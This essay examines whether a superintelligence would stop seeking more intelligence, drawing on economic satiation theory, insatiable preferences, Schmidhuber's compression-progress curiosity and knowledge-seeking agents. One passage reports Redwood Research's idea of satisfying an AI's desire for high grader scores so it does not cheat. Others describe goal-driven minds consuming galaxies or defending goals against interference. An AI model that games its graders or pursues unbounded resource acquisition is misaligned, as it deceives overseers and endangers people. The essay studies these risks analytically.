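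The people or organisations using a superintelligence of this kind would decide whether it kept seeking more intelligence. It would have a natural place to stop if they told it to complete one task, but if they told it to keep making itself more intelligent, it might continue for as long as a mind that wanted intelligence for its own sake.

### Pauses and permanent stops

The danger of creating a successor with other goals would mostly delay a superintelligence's attempts to improve itself. It could stop them permanently near the upper limit of intelligence, where the remaining gains would be too small to justify even a small risk. Menezes predicts a permanent stop, but only a mind that values its score over what the score measures would choose it. A mind on its own would also stay at Boyden's fixed point permanently, although another mind or a person might restart its progress. Drexler's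 systems could stop or restart whenever their users wished.

Whether a mind refuses to change itself, loses its motivation or waits for instructions depends on how it was made, including whether it can read its own goals and whether it has any goals when it has no instructions. These outcomes don't depend on whether it understands its environment, so any of them could happen while it still had almost everything to learn about the world.

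## What the comparison with food and other satiable goods shows

A mind might also stop seeking more intelligence because it has enough. After a good dinner, someone may turn down another plate, even if it is free and delicious, because eating it would add nothing. If intelligence is like food, a superintelligence could reach the same point even if it could still get smarter, had enough hardware and didn't fear its successor. Stopping would then be as rational as turning down the extra plate.

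### Gossen's law and the human stomach

The economic basis for this comparison is Hermann Heinrich Gossen's law of diminishing marginal utility. Under this law, each further portion of a good satisfies a person less than the portion before. Gossen set it out in a book he published in 1854 (Tubaro, *A Tale of Two Destinies*, 2014).

William Stanley Jevons, who reached the same idea independently, illustrated it in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) by dividing a day's food into ten parts. Someone who loses one part hardly suffers. Losing a second is noticeable, and each further loss is worse, until the person is close to starving. The last tenth is therefore worth very little to a person, even though food as a whole is worth almost everything. In the same way, a superintelligence could owe everything it achieves to its intelligence and still have no use for more, so we can't infer from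 the value of a mind's intelligence that it wants more.

A preference is satiable if some finite amount satisfies it fully. Suppose the first five portions of a meal are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and any more are worth nothing. The total reaches 15 and stays there, so a person who is full has no reason to eat more, even if the food is free. On Walsh's halving schedule, by contrast, every further step would add something.

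Jevons thought the value of another portion may sink to zero for food, water and air, but he saw "hardly a limit" to the desire for things that serve taste, science or curiosity. Adam Smith had drawn a similar contrast in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A rich man eats about as much as his poor neighbour, because "the narrow capacity of the human stomach" limits the desire for food. But he may live in a palace while the neighbour lives in a hovel, because the desire for fine buildings, clothes and furniture seems to have no limit.

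Smith also wrote that people who have more food than they can eat exchange the rest for other things, and that once half of society can feed everyone, the other half can work on other wants. A superintelligence that had done all it wanted in one area might likewise apply its intelligence to another.

The economist Friedrich von Wieser argued in *Natural Value* (1889) that even endless wants obey Gossen's law. A book collector's appetite seems to grow with every purchase, because each one brings a perfect library closer, but the collector has little or no desire for a second copy of the same book. Wieser thought that people similarly tire of repeating the same discovery, even though the total knowledge they crave is infinite.

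Whether more intelligence is worth having therefore depends partly on whether it lets the mind solve problems that were previously out of reach. If it only leads the mind to conclusions it would have reached just as easily anyway, it is like a second copy of a book rather than a new one.

### Food is consumed, but intelligence is mostly a tool

A mind might want intelligence for its own sake, as people want food to eat. But as a means to other goals, intelligence is more like an oven. A baker who isn't hungry may still want a second oven because customers want more bread. Economists call this derived demand, because demand for the tool comes from demand for what it produces.

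The value of a little more intelligence is then

(extra results it brings) × (value of each extra result)

More intelligence has no value if it brings no extra results or if those results have no value. A perfect checkers player, for example, gets no extra results from more intelligence. The comparison with food concerns the second case, since extra results can lose all their value even when more intelligence would still bring them.

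Intelligence differs from food in two ways. Eating fills the stomach whatever a person's goals are, but a mind has no organ that fills up with intelligence, so any limit on how much it wants has to come from its goals. Hunger also returns because the body uses up each meal, whereas intelligence remains after use. A mind with enough intelligence for its goals would only need to maintain it, so it could stop seeking more, while an eater has to keep finding food.

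Whether the demand for intelligence ends depends on the goal. Compare two machines that each calculate 1,000 digits of pi an hour. One wants only the first million digits, as soon as possible. The other wants as many digits as it can calculate in the million years it expects to run. Either can pause its work to make itself faster. If the upgrade takes x hours and makes the machine s times as fast, it is worth doing when

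x < R × (1 − 1/s)

For the first machine, R is the time it still needs to finish at its present speed. For the second, R is the time the machine has left to run.

| Time ahead (R) | Longest upgrade worth doing for 1% more speed | For double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours, with all million digits to do | 9.9 hours | 500 hours |
| 10 hours, with 10,000 digits to do | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| Nothing, with the task finished | none | none |
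| A million years, with no limit on digits | 9,900 years | 500,000 years |

The first machine has less and less use for an upgrade as it nears the end of its task, and none once it has finished, unless it starts to doubt its work like Bostrom's machine with the 32 paperclips. The second has a reason to work for thousands of years on a tiny improvement, though it may first need to spend its resources on a scarcer input, such as energy. Neither machine can learn anything more about pi from observation, so the difference between them comes entirely from their goals.

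### Money as a closer comparison

Money is more like intelligence than food is, because it helps with many goals and people mostly want it for what it buys. For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. But 8 to 39 percent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get.

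These answers describe an imagined life, and people who reached $10 million might find that they wanted more. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants rise as fast as incomes, using a US survey that ran from 1975 to 1991 and asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the psychologist Paul Bain objects that Easterlin analysed only selected parts of the data. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, by Bain and Bongiorno, reanalysed the full survey and found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that many people had none. Both analyses are limited by the list of ten goods, which leaves out most of what people might want.

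The surveys suggest that many people would be content with a finite amount of money, even though it is a general-purpose tool. But this may be partly because they have limited time to enjoy what money buys. According to Tubaro, Gossen saw limited time as the basic source of scarcity. A mind that could run more copies of itself would have more total time, so it might find uses for far more resources than a person could.

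In another way, a superintelligence might be easier to satisfy than a person. Jevons quotes the earlier economist T. E. Banfield, who held that satisfying a lower want creates a desire for something higher. Someone with enough to eat starts to care about clothes, and later perhaps about art. A mind that kept its goals fixed would not acquire new wants this way, so it could stay satisfied once it had met its original ones.

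### Wanting more than others have

In the survey of 33 countries, people with unlimited wants tended to value power and success. This fits the distinction John Maynard Keynes drew in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) between absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. Keynes expected people in progressive countries to be four to eight times better off within a century, and thought they might soon satisfy their absolute needs and prefer to spend their energy on other things. But he thought the desire for superiority might be insatiable, because it rises as people in general become better off. Skidelsky, in *How Much Is Enough*, likewise expects richer societies to become more acquisitive as relative wants grow stronger.

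Intelligence can serve either kind of need. A machine calculating pi needs a certain amount of it, however clever other machines are. But a mind keeping a secret from a codebreaker has to stay ahead of the codebreaker, so the amount it needs has no fixed limit.

Two minds that each want to be 10 percent more intelligent than the other can never both be satisfied. If they start equal and take turns overtaking each other, the leader after 50 turns will be about 117 times as intelligent as either was at the start, by whatever measure they use. Yet the mind that has just fallen behind will be as dissatisfied as the one that fell behind on the first turn. As in the contest for one prize, both keep improving even if their own projects don't require it.

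If a mind wants only to be the most intelligent in existence and there are no others, its wish is already satisfied. It would have a reason to seek more intelligence again only if it met a rival or feared that one might appear.

Keynes also criticised people who keep accumulating the means to an end without ever enjoying the end. He quotes a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect £2,000 from a professor. The professor offers him £4,000 if he waits another year, and the tailor agrees. The debt has been doubling like this for years, and the professor is sure he will never have to pay.

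A mind with an unlimited goal could fall into the same trap. Suppose its ability doubles with each year of self-enhancement, and what it achieves will be proportional to its ability when it stops and starts work. Waiting another year would always double what it could achieve, but if it always waits, it achieves nothing.

A risk of losing everything can give the mind a reason to stop waiting and start work. Under Tarsney's rule for the greatest acceptable risk, while the mind's ability doubles every year, it should accept a risk of up to 50 percent to wait another year. Once growth slows to 5 percent a year, even a 5 percent risk is slightly too high. So even a mind that can never have enough of what it wants may do best to stop enhancing itself and use the intelligence it has.

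### The economists' assumption of non-satiation

Much economic theory rests on a formal assumption called non-satiation. This assumption is narrower than the claim, which Bain points out is made in many economics textbooks, that people have unlimited wants. If unlimited wants were a law of rational choice, a superintelligence could never have enough.

Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that under certain conditions some set of prices will leave no market with more demand than supply. One condition is that for every bundle x a consumer could have, there is another possible bundle x′ such that

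u(x′) > u(x)

Here u is a number that is higher for bundles the consumer prefers. Each bundle lists the amount of every good and service, including the consumer's own work, at every place and date.

The condition covers whole bundles, so it allows people to have enough of any one good. Suppose someone's preferences are

u = min(meals, 3) + books

where min(meals, 3) means the number of meals up to a maximum of three. After the third meal, more food adds nothing. But one more book always makes the bundle better, so the condition holds. A mind could similarly have all the intelligence it wanted and still want more of something else.

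Arrow and Debreu also assume non-satiation in their model. They add that they need only assume that no bundle of goods attainable with present technology and resources would completely satisfy a consumer. Under this weaker assumption, a bundle that is currently out of reach could completely satisfy a consumer, and a superintelligence with better technology might reach it.

Economists may not take the assumption literally. Bain reports that a journal's chief editor, an economics professor, told him that very few economists do. The assumption is therefore no evidence that a superintelligence would always want more. Even if it is unrealistic for people, that wouldn't show that a superintelligence would be content.

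### One insatiable preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could have enough of almost everything and still never be satisfied. Their example of a satiable preference, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* on their book's website, is oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with plenty of air don't stockpile oxygen. But most people also want to make the world better, and would keep doing so for a long time if they kept finding cheap and easy ways. If even one of a mind's preferences is insatiable, the whole set is insatiable, however many of the others can be satisfied.

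The insatiable preference can be very weak. For example, suppose a mind's preferences are

u = min(oxygen, 3) + trees/1,000,000,000

and each unit of resources provides one unit of oxygen or one tree. With 100 units, it spends three on oxygen and 97 on trees. With a million units, it spends 999,997 on trees, even though it values each tree only a billionth as much as one of the first three units of oxygen.

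Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind with complicated goals is more likely to have at least one insatiable preference. If a mind has 20 preferences and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 88 percent. Preferences that look satiable may also not be. A mind that only wanted a particular car to be red could still use more energy to make sure of the colour and build defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

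Their argument shows that such a mind would always want more of something, but not necessarily more intelligence. The mind that wants trees has a limited budget, so it will make itself more intelligent only while doing so produces more trees than spending the same resources on land and seedlings would.

Trade-offs also limit what a weak preference can do. Suppose the same mind assigns a value of one millionth to leaving undisturbed each plot of desert that could hold one tree. It won't plant there, because it values the undisturbed plot a thousand times as much as the tree. This protects only things that the mind values more than trees. If it places no value on leaving the resources it needs for self-enhancement undisturbed, such as rocks in empty space, even its weak preference for trees is enough to make it use them.

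Putting a limit on how much a mind can value something also makes it easier to stop, but doesn't make the preference satiable. Suppose the trees are worth

1 − 1/2ⁿ

where n is the number of trees. The total can never exceed 1, although every tree still adds something. After 30 trees, all the trees the mind could ever add are worth less than a billionth, so it would stop if planting another took anything it valued more than that. If planting took nothing it valued, it would keep going.

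Even a fully satisfied mind might not stop seeking more intelligence. A satisficer is an agent that seeks a good enough result rather than the best one. The LessWrong post *unoptimised vs antioptimised* points out that most satisficers have little drive to go beyond their target, but also lose nothing by doing so. For example, a mind that wants at least three forests is equally happy with three million. Food is different in that too much of it causes disgust, as Wieser notes. A mind would be certain to level off only if it had a similar dislike of excess, or at least a reason to save the resources that further enhancement would use.

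Bostrom also distinguishes satiable values, such as wanting a comfortable home, which limited resources can fully satisfy, from insatiable ones, such as wanting as many happy lives as possible. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some preferences that AI systems might have, such as wanting a high score from a grader, to hunger. It suggests that developers satisfy these preferences so that the AI has no need to cheat. Redwood Research warns that an AI that also had ambitious preferences could then concentrate on those, as Smith's well-fed people turned to palaces and furniture.

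### A coherent possibility, but not a likely one by default

The comparison with food shows that a superintelligence could coherently level off. A mind could be rational, able to make itself more intelligent at no risk, and still content with the intelligence it has. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports this, since it implies that a vast intelligence could have a modest goal.

How likely such a mind is depends on how it gets its goals. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could easily make an AI that is extremely smart but doesn't bother to reshape the world. Commercial pressure also works against building one. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* notes that when some AI systems acted a bit lazily, the companies retrained them to push harder, and it predicts that harder tasks will require still more initiative.

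This pressure doesn't necessarily produce insatiable goals. Most tasks people give an AI have an end, and it can work hard on each one without wanting anything more once it finishes. But people feel full when they have eaten enough, and training for persistence gives an AI no similar sense that it has enough intelligence. Understanding its environment wouldn't provide one either, since the machine that wants endless digits of pi can understand its task perfectly and still want to calculate faster.

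## Whether it would turn to creativity, curiosity or play

People who have enough to eat may paint, collect beetles or play chess. Many writers expect a superintelligence that has met its practical needs to do something similar. If it did, whether it kept seeking more intelligence would depend on how much its art, science or games required.

### A cosmic artist and a cosmic scientist

In Scientific American, John Horgan compares two visions of a vastly superhuman mind. The novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon imagined that after billions of years, mind would become an artist whose works are universes. Freeman Dyson thought it would be a scientist, and argued from Gödel's theorem that the search for knowledge need never end.

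Stapledon's artist begins with a universe that contains only a rhythm of sound and silence. His later universes contain music that comes to life, creatures that live in space, and several kinds of time. The creatures often behave in ways he didn't plan. He learns from each universe until he becomes dissatisfied with it and attempts a more ambitious one, so creating makes him a more capable creator. But the series ends with a final universe that includes the essence of all the others, and after that only contemplation remains. The minds that grow up inside his universes are more like Dyson's scientist. When many galaxies merge into a single mind, it spends its last energy trying to understand the cosmos.

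*Time without end* (Dyson, 1979) asks whether a mind could go on learning forever with a limited supply of energy. Dyson suggested that life could slow down as the universe cooled and hibernate most of the time. In his example, the total time a mind experiences grows as the fourth root of the age of the universe, so the universe must become 16 times as old for that total to double. The total still has no upper limit, and a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

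Memory would limit this mind more than energy would. A fixed number of atoms can store only a limited number of digits. Dyson proposed storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which a mind could measure ever more precisely as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory grows only with the logarithm of time. Each doubling of the mind's experienced time adds the same amount of memory, so its lasting knowledge grows without limit but more and more slowly.

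Dyson also assumed that new galaxies would keep coming into view. Astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Bostrom notes that this will carry distant regions permanently out of reach. The scientist would then have to find more of its questions nearby or in mathematics.

Neither picture explains why the mind would want to create or learn. Dyson admitted that his conclusions might only reflect his own optimism. In a later book, quoted in *Freeman Dyson on human potential*, he wrote that we can no more expect to understand such a mind's thoughts than a monarch butterfly can understand ours.

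### Curiosity as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a motive that would suit both the artist and the scientist. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes a mind that records all its experience and looks for patterns that let it store the record in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write down, but it replaces long lists of the positions of falling apples. The mind's reward for learning something is

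(bits needed to store its experience before) − (bits needed afterwards)

The table applies this to four records, each a million bits long.

| Record | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark screen that the mind already expects to stay dark | a few dozen | a few dozen | 0 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Tosses of a coin that the mind discovers lands heads 80% of the time | 1,000,000 | about 722,000 | about 278,000 |
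| Binary digits that the mind discovers are those of pi | 1,000,000 | a few thousand | nearly 1,000,000 |

The dark screen is boring because the mind already knows the pattern, and the fair coin is boring because it has no pattern.

In Schmidhuber's theory, something is beautiful to an observer who can store it in few bits, and interesting only while the observer is still finding ways to store it in fewer. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting, while one in a completely unfamiliar style may sound like noise. The most rewarding song has a pattern that the listener hasn't learned yet but soon will.

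In Schmidhuber's view, artists and scientists both try to produce data with patterns that nobody has noticed before. Scientists can usually write the pattern down, whereas someone looking at a painting may feel that things fit together without being able to say how. Play works the same way. When he taught himself to juggle, he saw in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

Most of his evidence is examples like these. He also cites a 2005 experiment in which a related measure of surprise was better than some earlier measures at predicting where people look. But he leaves future experiments to test whether people's pleasure is greatest when their predictions improve fastest, and whether it disappears once the predictions are perfect.

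### When the world becomes predictable

If Schmidhuber is right, curiosity about any fixed record must run out, because a mind can save each bit through compression only once. A million-bit record can yield at most a million bits of reward, however many discoveries the mind makes. New experience brings further reward only if it contains patterns the mind hasn't learned. A mind that understands its environment will therefore get almost no reward from watching it.

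It could still find patterns by thinking. Suppose its record lists the best move in millions of Othello positions. A principle that gave these moves quickly would be progress for a mind with limited computing power, and some versions of Schmidhuber's theory count computing time as well as bits.

The mind could also invent things to discover. In 1997, Schmidhuber built a system in which two programs played against each other. Either could propose running a small program as an experiment and bet on the result. The other could bet against it or decline. To win, a program had to find an experiment whose result it could predict and its opponent could not. As each learned to predict what the other could, both had to find new experiments. They could continue like this without learning anything about the outside world.

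A curious superintelligence might turn from observing nature to mathematics, art and games. How long these held its interest would depend on how capable it was. Children enjoy noughts and crosses until they learn how to force a draw, and a superintelligence might tire of chess for the same reason.

### Knowledge seekers and noise

In 1990, Schmidhuber's programs, some of the earliest curious machines, earned a reward whenever they predicted wrongly, on the assumption that they would learn from their mistakes. A year later, he switched to rewarding improvement in their predictions, because a program rewarded for errors can keep watching random events forever.

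Ideal agents with unlimited computing power can have the same problem. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduced a relative of AIXI that needs no teacher to set its rewards, because its goal is to learn about its environment. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare several versions. A surprise seeker that gave an observation probability p earns −log₂ p for making it, so it earns more for less likely observations. An information seeker instead earns

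(uncertainty before the observation) − (uncertainty after it)

Its uncertainty is −Σ w log₂ w, where w is the probability it gives to each possible world.

For example, suppose an agent can either toss a coin it knows is fair or look into a box that always holds the same ball, which is equally likely to be red or blue.

| Action | Surprise seeker earns | Information seeker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing the coin | 1 bit every time | 0 |
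| Looking into the box | 1 bit the first time, then 0 | 1 bit the first time, then 0 |

The surprise seeker will soon spend all its time tossing the coin. In an experiment in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, each agent began next to a tile that produced random signals. The surprise seekers stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information seeker ignored it and explored normally. In a world without chance events, surprise always means that the agent was uncertain about something. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both kinds of agent eventually behave optimally in such a world.

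*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information. The agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, unlike the AIXI agent that never leaves its routine. It avoids traps it couldn't escape.

However, an information seeker runs out of things to learn once it knows which world it is in. If it begins with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, its uncertainty is 10 bits, so its total reward can never exceed 10 bits. After that, no action brings any reward, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. It would not turn to mathematics either, because an ideal agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. A real superintelligence would have limited computing power, like Schmidhuber's observer, so it could still have patterns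 left to find.

### Why intelligence need not bring curiosity

All these minds want to discover or create things from the start. A superintelligence might not want to, if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom compares the thesis to David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A mind might know everything about why people love music, but it would have no reason to write any unless it had some desire that music would satisfy.

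The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a mind could be highly intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

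Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity or a taste for refined culture, and that one that wanted only digits of pi would probably be easier to build.

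In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could learn enough to become superintelligent without curiosity, because it could estimate the value of information instead of enjoying learning. They think this works even for hunches. A curious person might dig at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure. A mind without curiosity could learn from such cases that oddities sometimes matter, and check them whenever doing so took little effort.

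Yudkowsky and Soares expect a vastly superhuman intelligence to refuse curiosity if someone offered it. They compare the offer to a pill that would make opening car doors delightful. The pill wouldn't make a person any better at buying groceries, and might leave them opening and closing the door all day.

Schmidhuber's reasons for giving machines curiosity are compatible with this argument. He thinks a sufficiently general learner would discover for itself how to explore usefully, but he would still build in curiosity because real machines have limited computing power and may go a long time without any other reward. Designers might therefore give an AI curiosity to speed up its learning, and it might come to value discovery for its own sake, as the AI in Salib's example came to value keys. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with something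 more efficient. But if discovery had become one of its final goals, it would have a reason to keep that goal as it improved itself.

### The endless cheesecake

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to novelty. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat as much cheesecake as possible, the tastier the better. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. With a billion galaxies to use, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice, until further improvements would be tiny. It would then turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat that until the end of time. It would know that people would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

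The search lasts so long because so much is at stake. Using one more galaxy for research reduces the amount of cheesecake by about a billionth, so it is worth doing if it makes the rest more than a billionth tastier. The best amount of research depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. If the mind has N galaxies and uses n of them for research, it should choose n to maximise

(N − n) × (tastiness of the best recipe after using n galaxies)

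| Galaxies available (N) | Best n if tastiness is 1 − 1/2ⁿ | Best n if tastiness is 1 − 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | about 32 |
| 1 million | 19 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 29 | about 32,000 |

A mind with more galaxies does more research but uses a smaller share of its galaxies for it. With a billion galaxies, even the slower improvements justify using only about 0.003 percent of them.

In this case, the mind's learning levels off while its activity continues. It would have finished developing any useful technology during the research stage, and would afterwards need only enough intelligence to keep production running and safe. It would still be turning one galaxy after another into cheesecake, which an observer might mistake for progress. Unlike Wieser's book collector, this mind is happy with endless copies of the same thing.

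### Boredom

The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou thinks advanced machines will probably get bored. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, he explains that boredom signals to an agent that its situation isn't engaging enough and drives it to do something else. Without boredom, an agent might learn the same fact over and over, so Elpidorou thinks machines that learn on their own need it. Researchers already try to program something like it into them. He warns that bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank, so anyone who confined a superintelligence might also have to keep it entertained.

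Elpidorou disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less than he seems to. He defines boredom by what it does, so a calculation that moves an agent on to something more useful might count as boredom even if the agent felt nothing. The cheesecake eater makes such calculations throughout its search and stops moving on only because it has found what it wants most. Elpidorou also predicts that an advanced AI's demand for engagement will grow rapidly. This would be true of a mind that wants to be engaged, but not of the cheesecake eater, which wants only cheesecake.

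### Whether creativity replaces self-enhancement

A superintelligence might need more intelligence to do art or mathematics well, though some people expect it to turn to these instead of improving itself. Schmidhuber notes that people who have studied the principles of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than people who haven't. A mind that could relate 500 notes at once, where a person can manage about seven, might write music with patterns no human could hear.

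How much intelligence a creative mind needs depends on whether it wants deeper discoveries or just new ones. Suppose it looks for patterns by running every possible program, shortest first, and gets through all those up to 40 bits long in its first year. There are about as many 41-bit programs as shorter ones, so these take another year. The 42-bit programs take two years and the 43-bit programs four. After about a thousand years, it has only reached 50 bits, but it still tries as many new programs each year as it did at the start.

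Creativity can give a mind an endless reason to improve itself, but only if the mind wants ever greater depth. To find programs that are one bit longer each year, for example, it must double its speed every year or find a better way to search. A mind that is happy with any new pattern never has to improve itself.

Even then, creation and self-enhancement would compete for resources, so a mind that wanted to simulate universes like Stapledon's might at some point prefer making more of them to improving its skill.

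A mind that wanted the pleasure of discovery, rather than just knowledge, could even choose to make itself less capable. People sometimes wish they could read a favourite novel again for the first time. Under Schmidhuber's formula, a mind could collect the same reward twice by keeping its data, forgetting the pattern and then finding it again. It might also play with a handicap, as a strong chess player might start without a queen to make a game against a beginner more interesting.

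### Could interesting discoveries run out?

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do in a "solved world", where technology handles every practical task. In his essays on "fun theory", Yudkowsky asks whether people could ever run out of fun. Even a mind that loved discovery might stop seeking more intelligence if nothing interesting remained to find.

A superhuman intelligence might lose interest even if mathematics never runs out. It can discover each law of nature only once, and the most important laws may be few. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large gains in compression. If the largest gains came early, later ones might feel like filling in details.

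Invented worlds could provide more to discover. Someone who makes up the laws of a new universe knows those laws, but may not know what follows from them. Stapledon's artist could therefore create worlds for Dyson's scientist to study.

A mind with a limited memory can't have new thoughts forever, because its memory has only finitely many possible states. This limit is extremely remote, since even 400 bits of memory have more possible states than there will be seconds in the next 10^100 years. But most of those states would differ in ways that nobody would find interesting, so a mind might run out of interesting thoughts long before it had to repeat itself exactly, though nobody knows how many interesting thoughts there are.

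### Minds with and without human-like values

A superintelligence could get human-like values from its designers or inherit them from a person. Bostrom considers a detailed digital copy of a person's brain, which might keep some of that person's motives as it became more intelligent, although the copying or the later changes could corrupt them.

Dyson's hopes and Schmidhuber's theory fit a mind like this best. As its surroundings became familiar, it would probably turn to harder mathematics, new kinds of art and invented games, and seek more intelligence when these required it. Elpidorou would expect it to become restless if it couldn't find them. But if it could edit its own mind, it might remove its boredom instead and enjoy the same song forever. Someone who dislikes boredom only because it is unpleasant might welcome this, while someone who values variety for its own sake would refuse.

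Without human-like values, a superintelligence would explore only while exploring helped it achieve its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this by default, because they think developers who rush to build ever smarter AI have very little chance of giving it the right values by luck. They add that it would be tragic if things like humour disappeared as a result.

A mind might also have strange tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one with 200 desires, including one for a kind of symmetry that people don't care about and another for computer code that uses memory elegantly. It could pursue these as inventively as any human artist and still have little or no interest in music.
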